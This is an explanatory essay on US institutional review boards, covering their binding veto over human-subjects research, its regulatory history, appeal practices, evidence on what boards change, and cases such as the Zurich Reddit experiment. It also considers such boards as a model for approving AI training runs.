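# Institutional review boards as binding veto bodies and as a model for reviewing AI training runs

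## What an institutional review board is, and what an AI training run is

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve certain research on people before the research begins. In the United States, the requirement covers most studies that the federal government conducts or funds, and trials of new drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. If it refuses, no university or hospital official can let the study go ahead. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, counted about 2,300 US boards run by about 1,800 organizations, based on registration data from April 2021. Most of the boards are at universities.

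Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have a similar committee review a training run before it starts, with the same power to refuse. A training run is the computation that produces or further trains an AI model.

Two offices within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversee the existing boards. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversees research that HHS funds or conducts. It applies the Common Rule, a federal policy on human-subjects research that HHS and 19 other departments and agencies follow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its own, similar regulations to trials of the products it regulates. Research that involves neither federal money nor an FDA-regulated product can escape federal review, although many universities choose to send all their studies to a board and a few states have laws that cover more research.

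### One protocol, from submission to decision

Suppose a cardiologist at a university wins a federal grant to test an unapproved heart drug on 200 patients. Both OHRP and the FDA have authority over the trial. The cardiologist writes a protocol, which states the study's aim and procedures, and submits it to the board with the consent form that patients will sign.

Whether the Common Rule applies depends on two definitions in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", so a doctor who tries an unusual treatment only to help her patient is practising medicine rather than doing research. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either studies information or biological specimens obtained by intervening or interacting with the person, or obtains, uses,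 studies or generates private information or specimens that can readily be traced to the person. The heart patients are human subjects under the first part of this definition. A colleague who only read their named medical records would also have human subjects, under the second part.

Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule, including anonymous surveys, comparisons of ordinary teaching methods, and taste tests of wholesome food. GAO cites OHRP guidance that institutions should have someone other than the investigator decide whether a study is exempt, and that this person should know the regulations well. A few exempt categories still need a limited check by the board. For instance, if a survey records damaging answers together with names, a reviewer has to confirm that the researchers will keep the data confidential.

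Expedited review, the next step up, is open to studies that are on a list HHS publishes and involve no more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Drawing a small amount of blood from healthy adults is a standard example. The board's chair, or an experienced member the chair picks, can review the study without a meeting. That reviewer may approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

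The heart drug study goes to the full board, which has at least five members. A majority of them must attend the meeting, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science, and a majority of those present must approve the study. Before approving it, the members must find that the design avoids unnecessary risk and that the remaining risk is reasonable in relation to any benefit to the patients and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. They must also find that the cardiologist will choose patients fairly, obtain and document their consent, and, where appropriate, monitor the data for safety and protect privacy.

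To obtain informed consent, the cardiologist must tell each patient what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, starting with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part. The cardiologist must also explain that this is research, how long it will last, what the foreseeable risks are, what other treatments exist, and that leaving carries no penalty. The consent form may not ask patients to give up any legal rights. A board can waive consent for some minimal-risk research that would be impracticable otherwise. Even when patients consent, the board must separately find that the risks are reasonable, so it may refuse a trial whose dangers every volunteer would accept.

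The board sends its decision in writing. If it refuses, it must give reasons and let the cardiologist respond. University officials can still decline to host a trial the board has approved, but if they agree, enrolment can start. The board then reviews a study of this kind at least once a year, and the cardiologist must get its approval for any change to the protocol, unless the change is needed immediately to protect a patient. The board can suspend the trial if investigators ignore its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

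### How prior review became law

In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, began a study of how untreated syphilis develops. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the study included 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. Researchers did not obtain informed consent, and they told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study continued until 1972, when an Associated Press story brought it to public attention and an advisory panel called it "ethically unjustified".

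While that study was still running, the Public Health Service began requiring the institutions it funded to review research on people. In December 1965 its advisory council resolved that the Service should support such research only if the investigator's colleagues had first reviewed the investigator's judgment. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, made this a condition of research grants on 8 February 1966 and extended it to nearly all the Service's awards that July. *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) required a committee to reach its own decision on the rights and welfare of the subjects, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. Its members were to have "no vested interest in the specific project".

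That condition points to the problem that prior review was meant to solve. Without such review, the investigator decides whether a study's risks are acceptable, while standing to gain a grant, a publication or a discovery if the study goes ahead. Even an honest researcher who believes in a drug will tend to see its promise more vividly than its dangers, and the patient will suffer the harm if that judgment is wrong.

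In *PHS Grant-Supported Research With Human Subjects*, a 1967 talk, Confrey, who directed the grants division of the National Institutes of Health, described two extremes. One was to rely on the professional integrity of scientists. The other was to put the federal government in charge, on the view that researchers are often too preoccupied with discovery to protect their subjects. Confrey thought that public concern and the scale of public spending ruled out the first, and that the tens of thousands of grants and contracts made federal supervision of each project infeasible. The Public Health Service therefore set the standard and left the reviewing to local committees at the institutions. From November 1966, an institution without an approved written assurance could receive no grant for work with human subjects. By July 1967, more than 1,000 grantees had submitted an assurance and none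 had refused, though Confrey admitted that this might show either agreement with the policy or merely a reluctance to put funding at risk.

The early scheme had two weaknesses. First, the sample assurance that the Service circulated called the committees "advisory groups", although each institution had to explain how it would ensure that investigators followed the advice. Second, the policy applied to grants and awards, but the Service was conducting the Tuskegee study itself, and that study continued for another six years.

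Histories of research ethics often give the leading role to Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthesiologist who published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 1966. The article described 22 studies that Beecher considered unethical or questionable, all by researchers at respected institutions, whom he did not name. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, credit the article with laying the groundwork for today's review committees. That credit needs some caution, because the Surgeon General's first policy came out four months before the article. However, Beecher had presented eighteen such cases to journalists in the spring of 1965, and prominent newspapers had reported them. Beecher himself did not want committees. He thought a conscientious and compassionate investigator was the best protection a subject could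 have, whereas the new policy placed the investigator's judgment under review.

After the Tuskegee revelations, Congress held hearings and turned a funding condition into a statute. The National Research Act, which President Nixon signed on 12 July 1974, required institutions to have an IRB if they applied to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (now HHS) for money for biomedical or behavioral research on people. The mandate covered only the department's own research and grants, as the bioethicist Alexander Capron points out in a comment published with the Hastings Center's essay *National Research Act at 50* (2024). Other agencies kept their own rules for years afterwards. The essay itself describes the mandate as covering all federally funded research.

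The Act also created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind such research. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report, reproduced in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those who are not, and it is the basis of the duty to obtain informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm, increasing possible benefits and reducing possible harms as far as one can, so reviewers have to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits, and it governs the choice of subjects. The commission did not rank the principles and acknowledged that they would not settle every dispute. People still have to decide what to do when the principles conflict, as they may over a risky study of sick children that could help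 only future patients.

Turning the principles into one federal policy took more than a decade. The department issued new regulations in 1981, and in December of that year a presidential commission recommended that every agency adopt the same core rules. The commission wanted the agencies to do this in 180 days, according to Capron. The agencies published the Common Rule on 18 June 1991.

The federal agencies behind the Common Rule did not finish a major revision until January 2017. Most of it took effect in January 2019, though it is called the 2018 Requirements in federal texts. The revision widened the exemptions, ended routine yearly re-review for many minimal-risk studies, and required consent forms to begin with the key facts. From 2020, it also required most federally funded studies at multiple US institutions to use a single board. HHS had proposed extending the rule beyond federally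 funded research but dropped the idea, so whether the Common Rule applies to a study still depends largely on who pays for it.

### How a developer makes an AI model

The AI models behind current chatbots are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers give the network an enormous quantity of text, often with images and other data, and have it repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch, the training software measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. This process can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Predicting text well requires some command of grammar, facts and reasoning, and the network acquires a good deal of each. After pretraining, however, it does not yet reliably do what a user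 asks.

Further training changes that. Developers commonly show the model examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program. A person or an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose what to reward but do not directly choose what the network learns in order to earn the reward, so they discover much of what a model can do, and how it behaves, by testing it. During the run they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. They can test a checkpoint while the run continues. Checkpoints also let engineers halt a run and later resume it from the same place, although the halt leaves chips idle and delays the run.

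A finished model, or a promising checkpoint, usually goes first to the developer's own staff, who may use it to write software or help build its successor. Public release comes later and takes one of two main forms. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, which it can withdraw, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall every copy.

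A review just before release would come too late to prevent some harms. Partway through training, a model might become able to find and exploit security flaws. Employees might then give it access to the company's systems, and a thief might copy a checkpoint the public doesn't know about. Before the run starts, though, there is no trained model to test. Anyone who wants an outside reviewer to hold a veto therefore has to decide where to put an approval gate, a point in development that the developer may not pass without the reviewer's consent.

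Interest in IRBs as a model for AI goes back to a problem that research review was meant to address in 1966, when researchers were judging the risks of their own studies. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, likewise has to judge whether its own run is safe enough to continue. It makes that judgment after spending heavily on the run and while competitors are training their own models, and much of the harm from a mistake could fall on people outside the company.

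## The rule that officials may not override the board

Federal regulations make a board's refusal binding on the institution. The institution's officials may further review a study the board has approved, and may approve or reject it, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB" (45 CFR 46.112, 2020).

Under section 46.112, officials cannot approve research until the board has approved it. People often summarize this as a ban on overruling refusals, but it also applies when the board has not made a decision. Suppose the cardiologist with the heart drug has a grant and 200 willing patients, and the board keeps postponing its meeting. Section 46.112 prevents the dean from letting the trial begin, which a ban on overruling refusals would not do because the board has refused nothing.

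| | Officials approve | Officials refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Board has approved | The study may start | The study may not start |
| Board has refused, or has not decided | The study may not start, and the officials' approval has no effect | The study may not start |

The board and the officials each hold a veto, so a study goes ahead only if both approve it. Officials may have reasons to refuse that are outside the board's remit, such as cost or a shortage of nurses. The rule protects patients from an institution that is too eager to run a study, but it doesn't help a researcher whose institution is too cautious, since officials may turn down even a study that the board thought excellent.

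### The provisions around it

Section 46.109 of the Code, *IRB review of research* (2020), lets the board require changes before it approves a study. Section 46.112 makes those changes binding on officials. If the board approves the heart trial on condition that it excludes patients with kidney disease, the dean cannot drop the condition, because the board never approved a trial that includes them.

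The voting rule in section 46.108 can block a study even when no majority votes against it. On a board of eleven, at least six members must attend, and if only six do, four must approve. A three-three tie leaves the study unapproved. So does a vote of three to one with two abstentions, because the rule requires a majority of the members present, not of the votes cast. If one of the six has a stake in the drug and leaves the room, the board loses its quorum and can't act on that study. The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) accepts that a quorum can fail in this way, although a board may let the conflicted member stay in the room without deliberating or voting.

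The full board also cannot act unless a non-scientist attends. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974) reports that when the government proposed that every quorum include someone who did not work for the institution, some respondents objected that this would give outsiders an "absentee veto". The objection makes sense only if research is blocked when a committee cannot meet, just as it is when the committee votes no. The Department kept outsiders on the committees but dropped the requirement that a quorum include one.

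Officials still cannot override the board when a study goes through expedited review. Under section 46.110, a single reviewer can approve a study but cannot disapprove it. A reviewer who declines to approve it can pass it to the full board, and officials have no approval to rely on until the board acts. Expedited review does relax the process by letting one member approve a study on behalf of the whole board, and the regulation requires only that the board keep its other members informed of such approvals.

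Under section 46.111, a study must satisfy the board on every criterion for approval, including risk, the choice of subjects, consent and, where relevant, safety monitoring and privacy. The board therefore may not accept defective consent because the results would be valuable. It also may not count the possible long-range effects of applying what the study discovers. The regulation has no matching list of findings for a refusal, and requires only that the board give its reasons and hear the investigator's response. A study therefore does not start if the board is in doubt about any criterion.

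Under section 46.113, the board can suspend or terminate its approval after a study begins. It must promptly report its reasons to the investigator, the institution's officials and the head of the federal department or agency, so the institution cannot settle the matter privately. Federal regulators can go further and suspend all of an institution's research.

Investigators must also stop all research activity with subjects if approval expires before the board renews it, according to OHRP guidance archived in 2009. They may continue with patients already enrolled if they judge this to be in the patients' best interests, but they must tell the board promptly, and the board can disagree and stop them. For studies that still need periodic renewal, the board's inaction therefore blocks research midway as well as at the start.

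The FDA has its own copy of the rule in section 56.112 of title 21, *Review by institution*. It differs from the Common Rule's version only in referring to "these regulations" instead of "this policy". So if the cardiologist gave up the federal grant and took a drug company's money, the dean still could not start the heart trial without a board's approval.

### How the rule reached its present wording

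By the end of 1971 the government no longer treated committees as the "advisory groups" of its 1960s sample assurance. Under a guide from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1971), officials could disapprove or further restrict what a committee had approved, but they could not lift its "disapprovals, restrictions, or conditions". Only the committee or another review group that the Department had accepted in the institution's assurance could do that. The guide also barred anyone from using the Department's money to carry out plans that the committee had not approved.

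The guide is dated 1 December 1971, the year before the press exposed the Tuskegee study. The rule against overriding the board was already a condition of the Department's grants and contracts by then, so the binding veto did not begin as Congress's response to that scandal.

The rule became a regulation on 30 May 1974, as section 46.18, six weeks before President Nixon signed the National Research Act. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975) replaced the word "committee" with "Board" and changed little else in the section. The 1975 notice also quotes the part of the Act that the regulations were meant to carry out. In it, Congress told the Department to require each applicant to establish a board "to review" research in order to protect the subjects' rights. The quoted clause contains nothing about approval, or about what officials may do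 after a refusal. So for research that the Department funded, the veto came from the Department's regulations rather than from the statute, which required only review.

The present wording dates from January 1981. A source note in the Code for the FDA's *Review by institution* traces it to the agency's rule of 27 January. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy* (1981), published the day before, included a section 46.112. The Department described its own provisions on the functions and responsibilities of boards as nearly identical to the FDA's. The Department's rule also exempted most survey and interview research, so boards kept their veto but lost much of the research they had used it on. Other agencies adopted the wording with the Common Rule, and it appears word for word in the Social Security Administration's *Review by institution*.

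The new wording combined two sections of the 1974 rules, one that protected refusals and conditions from interference and another that barred research no committee had approved. The present text is looser in one respect, because it requires approval by "an IRB", whereas under the 1970s text only a board named in the institution's assurance could undo a refusal.

### How a veto differs from advice, a licence and an appeal

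A review is advisory if the decision-maker may lawfully ignore its conclusion, even if every researcher follows the advice. Likewise, a board can hold a veto without ever having refused a study. The difference appears only when the reviewers object and the people in charge want to go ahead anyway.

Government officials examine and decide each application for a government licence. An IRB applies federal criteria, but most of its members are colleagues of the researcher, and federal offices usually supervise the system without ruling on individual protocols. A study may need both kinds of permission. Under the 1975 regulations, an institution whose project involved a new drug needed the board's approval and also had to certify that 30 days had passed without the FDA asking the sponsor to hold off, or that the FDA had waived the wait.

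The board's veto binds the institution's own leaders more tightly than it binds the government. Section 46.112 prevents "officials of the institution", such as a dean, from overriding the veto. But another part of the Common Rule lets the head of a federal department waive the rule's requirements for particular research, if no other law forbids this and the alternative procedures respect the Belmont principles.

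An appeal weakens a board's veto if another official, such as the provost, can approve a study the board refused. The board is then only an adviser, whatever the policy calls it. An appeal to the board itself leaves the veto intact, since any change is the board's own decision. Federal regulations guarantee the researcher only an opportunity to respond to a disapproval, in person or in writing. The 1971 guide went further, stating that the Department might insist on a mechanism for appeals by both investigators and subjects.

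### Four hard cases

Section 46.112 bars officials from approving a study that the board has not approved, but it does not bar them from pressing the board to change its mind. A dean who wants a study to go ahead may telephone the chair, offer to pay for extra safety monitoring, or ask the board to reconsider, and the board may give way without anyone having broken the rule. Some institutions therefore try to prevent such pressure. Middle Tennessee State University's policy, *Appealing IRB Decision*, tells researchers not to contact university officials and executives after a denial. Its stated reason is that HHS regulations bar the administration from involvement in the IRB process. That overstates the law, since section 46.112 expressly allows officials to review what the board has approved, but the ban is a sensible local precaution.

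A researcher who revises a protocol and resubmits it does not override the board's veto. The board disapproved one plan for answering a question, and it may well accept another. If the cardiologist halves the dose and adds weekly heart scans, the trial is a different one, and the board must judge its risks afresh. A persistent researcher might wear a board down, but the board would still have to approve the final version.

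Policies on internal appeals vary widely. MTSU treats every board action as final and allows no appeal, although researchers can take grievances to the chair or the compliance office. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on IRB Actions to Disapprove Research* (2020) lets investigators appeal to the board in writing. The board's second decision is final and cannot be appealed to university or health system officials. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's *Appeal IRB Decision* (2025) allows appeals against disapprovals, required revisions and findings of non-compliance, but if an appeal fails, the institution cannot override the board.

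Mid Michigan College's *IRB Appeals* describes the most elaborate arrangement. The board names an ad hoc committee of at least three people, all acceptable to both the board and the investigator, to review the protocol a second time. The committee cannot override the board, because it sends its decision back to the board, which takes the final action. If the college let the committee approve studies itself, the committee would have to qualify as an IRB and follow all the rules on IRB membership and voting.

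The veto is weakest when a sponsor takes the protocol to a second board. FDA guidance acknowledges that the agency's regulations do not prohibit a sponsor from submitting a study to another board after the first has disapproved it, but says that the second board should receive the first board's written reasons. Independent IRBs, which are outside the institutions that conduct or sponsor research and usually charge per review, have policies for this situation. Advarra, for example, hears written appeals against its own disapprovals and requires anyone who then goes elsewhere to tell the next board what happened. The second board can weigh the first board's objections and still approve the study, which then has the approval of "an IRB".

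A study inside a hospital with its own board is harder to move to another board. According to the FDA, an independent board may generally review such a study only by written agreement with the hospital's administration or its in-house board. Because the administration's agreement is enough, the guidance as written would let a dean sign one after the hospital's board had refused the study, and the independent board could then give the approval that the dean cannot. A local policy like the one at Johns Hopkins, which makes the in-house board's decision final, seems to prevent this. Federal funding can also limit the choice of board. Where a study at several institutions must use a single board, the funding agency either names that board or decides whether to accept the one that the lead institution proposes.

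Under this rule, only a board can approve research, but the rule is fairly flexible about which board. The practical effect of a refusal therefore depends on how easily the applicant can find another board.

### Advice without a veto: the Zurich Reddit experiment

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich asked the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate. The project comprised four studies, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, and one of them would use AI agents in online forums. The researchers ran that study on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reported that AI bots posted 1,783 comments there over four months without the users' knowledge.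 The bots' invented identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. A university spokesperson then said, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had told the researchers the study was "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson said such assessments "are recommendations that are not legally binding". The university told Ho (2025) of the *Washington Post* that the researchers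 themselves were responsible for carrying out the project and publishing the results.

The committee had thus spotted two of the main problems a year before the public did. The researchers went ahead without telling the users, and nobody had to overrule the committee because it had no power to withhold permission. They later acknowledged breaking the forum's rules but argued that the importance of studying AI persuasion justified it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its "approval" of the study, though that approval meant little when the reviewers could not refuse it.

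A US board with authority over the study could have made the same three points conditions of approval. The researchers would then have had to redesign the experiment, obtain the moderators' permission or abandon it, and no dean could have excused them. It is less certain that a US board would have insisted, because boards can waive consent for some minimal-risk research. The Zurich ethics committee later judged the risks of this study to be minimal, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

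The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the university also promised a more rigorous review process, and the faculty committee said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments on their platforms. Those changes would reveal objections sooner, but researchers will remain free to proceed despite them unless the university also gives the committee the power to refuse studies.

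## What boards do with the veto and whether research is safer

US boards have the veto power that the Zurich committee lacked, but they rarely refuse a study outright. They mostly use it to demand changes, and most of those changes are to consent forms.

The first known national survey of boards took place in 1969, three years after the Public Health Service made review a condition of its grants. Barber, Lally, Makarushka and Sullivan surveyed 300 biomedical boards by interviewing one person at each institution. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, 34% of the boards had never modified or rejected a project. That figure may be too high, because the person interviewed may have forgotten some cases or never heard of them.

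Boards were busier by the mid-1970s. The national commission that wrote the Belmont Report hired the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center to study reviews conducted between July 1974 and June 1975 at a sample of 61 institutions. Interviewers spoke to more than 2,000 investigators, over 800 board members and other people who knew the boards well, and almost 1,000 research subjects or people who had consented on their behalf. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the commission's account of the results in 1978.

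Two decades later, Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998) conducted another national study for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*. It covered 491 boards and used questionnaires about reviews in 1995. They heard from 394 chairs and 632 investigators, though only 53% of the investigators they approached replied.

Two smaller studies counted decisions directly. Chlebowski (1984) followed one teaching hospital's board for a year, and Cleary (1987) asked the heads of political science departments what had happened to their colleagues' projects.

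| Reviews studied | Approved unchanged | Changed, queried or deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan survey, 61 institutions, 1974–75 | 44% | 50% | No separate figure (6% had no data) |
| Chlebowski, 168 new protocols at one hospital | 27.9% approved without comment | 64.4% approved with comment, 7.7% deferred | None |
| Cleary, 181 political science projects | 159 projects | 22 projects | None |
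| Bell and colleagues, 632 investigators, 1995 | No separate figure | 43% of investigators changed their protocols | No separate figure |

The Michigan percentages add up to 100 without any entry for refusals, so they don't give a refusal rate. The hospital's record is more informative. Its board officially refused no protocols, but it deferred 13 because the design seemed unlikely to answer the question, lay members worried about protection, or the consent form had major problems. Nine came back and won approval. The other four, about 2% of the year's new protocols, went no further.

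The figures from 1995 seem to conflict. Of the boards that Bell and colleagues studied, 73% approved no more than a quarter of protocols as submitted, and 34% approved none that way. Yet fewer than half of the investigators reported changing anything. This may partly be because the board figures count boards and the investigator figure counts protocols, so a small board that often asks for changes affects the board figures as much as a large one that handles hundreds of studies. Investigators may also have ignored trivial edits. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) cites a study prepared for NIH as showing that boards reject few proposals outright and approve fewer than 20% as submitted.

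Later work has not produced a good estimate of the national refusal rate. Nesom, Petrof and Moore surveyed 55 board directors for *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States* and noted that there was still little systematic research on the boards' basic features.

### What the boards changed

In the Michigan survey, boards required changes concerning consent in a quarter of projects, and changes to the scientific design, the choice of subjects, the risks, or confidentiality in 3% to 4% each. The pattern was similar twenty years later. Of the investigators who told Bell and colleagues that they had changed their protocols, 78% had changed the consent form, 21% the procedure for obtaining consent, 14% the protection of privacy, 11% recruitment, and 6% the scientific design.

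The contrast was sharper for multisite studies that originated elsewhere. Among boards, 54% changed the consent form in at least half of these protocols, while only 3% changed the research procedures that often. A local board could reword the form its own patients would read, but changing the procedures at one site would have made that site's data hard to combine with data from the other sites.

The Michigan researchers then checked whether this editing had improved the forms. They scored each form for completeness by looking for six elements mentioned in the regulations: the purpose of the research, its procedures, its risks, its benefits, the freedom to withdraw, and an invitation to ask questions. They scored readability with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Finally, they compared the version the investigator submitted with the version the board approved.

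The consent forms' average scores for completeness and readability did not differ significantly before and after review, even among forms that the boards had changed. The boards were no more likely to request changes to an incomplete or difficult form than to a good one. Only 18% of the forms in use were complete or nearly so. Thirty percent did not mention risk, and most of those came from studies whose investigators thought there was at least a small chance of minor harm. No more than 15% were as easy to read as *Time* magazine.

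The scoring was crude, so some edits may have helped patients without affecting the scores. For example, a board that made an investigator replace "slight discomfort" with an honest description of a painful procedure would have earned no credit for completeness, because the form already mentioned a risk. Still, the boards spent much of their effort on forms that most patients would have struggled to use, and they almost never changed the rest of the consent process. In fewer than 1% of studies, a board changed who sought consent, when or where they sought it, or whether a witness was present.

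### Why refusals are rare

One would expect a powerful board to refuse few trials, because its veto leads researchers to change their protocols to get approval. Suppose the cardiologist with the heart drug knows that the board will not accept a trial without weekly blood tests. She will put the tests in the protocol before she submits it. If she leaves them out, the board will ask for them, and she will probably agree, because she can't enrol anyone without its approval.

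Some evidence suggests that researchers anticipate the board in this way. The Michigan researchers found that the boards that changed consent forms most often also approved the most complete ones. The forms those boards received were already more complete than the forms sent elsewhere, so the editing was not directly responsible. Investigators at those institutions had apparently learned what the board would demand. When Bell and colleagues asked investigators to rate influences on the protection of subjects, 64% gave a high rating to steps that investigators took while developing their protocols, compared with 58% for the board's own actions.

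The sociologist Laura Stark observed board meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) and found that members often settled a new case by recalling how they had handled a similar one. A researcher who has been through review several times, or has a colleague on the board, can learn these "local precedents", as Stark calls them, and write a protocol that fits them. Members also looked for signs of the investigator's character in the paperwork, so careless errors in an application could make them doubt that the applicant would be careful with the people in the study.

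The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members for *The Ethics Police?* (2015). Many played down their power, saying they merely applied federal regulations, but they also described decisions that required a lot of judgment. Researchers tend to disagree with them about their power, since they cannot begin without the board's consent. They may take a request as an order even when the chair sincerely means it as a suggestion.

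But a weak board would also refuse very few studies. It might correct the wording of a consent form and still approve the dangerous part of the study. Board members who expect to submit their own protocols soon may be reluctant to reject a colleague's, and a board short of expertise may find wording easier to judge than pharmacology.

There is evidence for this explanation too. Lidz and colleagues documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 boards at ten large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. In half of the reviews, they did not discuss how the study's risks compared with its benefits, a judgment the regulations require them to make. In 21% of reviews of studies above minimal risk, they did not address ways to reduce the risk. Members may have weighed these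 matters privately before the meeting and seen no problem worth raising. But without discussion, the board won't correct members who misjudged the risks.

Looking for approved studies that a competent board should have stopped or changed is a better test of a veto than the refusal rate, which alone can't distinguish a strong veto from a weak one. The federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments did something similar in the mid-1990s. It had two people read the documents for each of 125 studies, 84 of them involving radiation, that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. The readers rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). By the National Academies' summary, 68% of the studies received a 1 or 2 and 14% received a 4 or 5, and every study in the second group carried more than minimal risk. A common fault was a consent form that led patients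 to expect a benefit from an experimental drug when any benefit was very unlikely.

The committee's readers used their own judgment and had only documents to rate, and a poor rating did not mean that anyone had been hurt. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that boards reject few proposals because researchers and reviewers have already dealt with every serious problem.

A veto also has no effect on a study that the board never sees. In Bell and colleagues' survey, a third of chairs reported that investigators had started research without approval, the violation chairs cited most often. In the Michigan survey, a quarter of boards had learned within the previous year of research that had not been reviewed or had departed substantially from what they had approved.

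### The argument from history

The usual argument that boards have made research safer is a comparison of the periods before and after they became compulsory. In the earlier period, government doctors left syphilis untreated for decades, and Beecher filled an article with questionable studies from respected institutions. Such abuses seem to have become much rarer since. Bell and colleagues agreed, writing that the investment in boards "appears to have achieved its desired aim", by which they meant a lower likelihood of serious abuse.

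If abuses fell after 1966, nobody knows how much of the fall to credit to review, because much else changed over the same years. The FDA began requiring investigators to obtain consent in 1962, before the Public Health Service required committees. The exposure of the Tuskegee study changed what doctors and the public would tolerate. Researchers also had to think about being sued. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 67% of investigators said that awareness of their liability had a high impact on the protection of subjects, a larger share than said the same of the board's actions.

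Counting scandals is also a poor way to measure abuse. The Tuskegee study ran for forty years before the press exposed it, so a decade without known scandals may still have had abuses that nobody has uncovered. Comparing injuries before and after a country creates a committee can make a useful committee look harmful. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) point out in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working* that injuries might rise because researchers have moved on to studying more serious illnesses, where patients may reasonably accept greater risks.

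The historical argument is more convincing for the most flagrant abuses than for ordinary risks. Coleman and Bouësseau think that almost any system of prior review will do some good where none existed, because it forces researchers to write a protocol and document consent. The Tuskegee doctors probably could not have described their plan honestly to a modern board and obtained its approval. But this does not show whether boards improve trials run by honest investigators who have written a protocol and intend to seek consent, as most do.

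In the Michigan survey, investigators reported harm to subjects in 3% of projects, and most of it was trivial or only temporarily disabling. The share rose from zero in projects that investigators had considered risk-free to 12% in those they rated as moderately risky. Five people died in three cancer studies, two of which included subjects who were already close to death.

These numbers give a rough idea of how dangerous reviewed research was in 1975, but not of how dangerous it would have been without review. They also relied on investigators to report harm in their own projects. Subjects' accounts were less reassuring. Of those interviewed, 13% had run into unexpected difficulties, and one in ten had not understood that they were taking part in research. These subjects were volunteers and may not have been typical. Boards often had no better information, since only half had any policy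 on reporting injuries.

### Two deaths in approved studies

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that stops the body from clearing ammonia properly, which he controlled with diet and medication. In September 1999 he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial aimed to find a safe dose for a treatment that might later help babies with the severe form, and could not be expected to cure him. Doctors infused a modified virus carrying a working gene into an artery leading to his liver. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days later.

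The university's board had approved the trial, and both the FDA and an NIH advisory committee had reviewed it. Afterwards the FDA found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level exceeded the protocol's limit. It also found that they had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and the consent form had left out the deaths of monkeys that had received a related treatment. The university disputed parts of the government's case and settled it in 2005 without admitting liability.

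Much of what went wrong happened after approval. A board can insist on a limit for ammonia, but it isn't there when a doctor decides to overlook a reading. It can suspend a trial for unexpected harm only if somebody reports the harm. The veto at the start therefore protected Gelsinger only as far as the researchers followed the approved plan and told the board what they saw.

Ellen Roche's death two years later was more directly a failure of review. Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins, volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. Researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug that the FDA had not approved for inhalation. She developed a cough, then lung failure, and died on 2 June 2001, about a month after the dose.

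Reports published in the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage. OHRP concluded that neither the investigator nor the board had found them, and that the consent form did not make clear that inhaling the drug was experimental. The researchers had also not promptly told the board that an earlier volunteer had developed a cough. The board had the power to stop the study, but approved it without knowing about the lung damage reports, which were available in a medical library and gave it a reason to stop the study.
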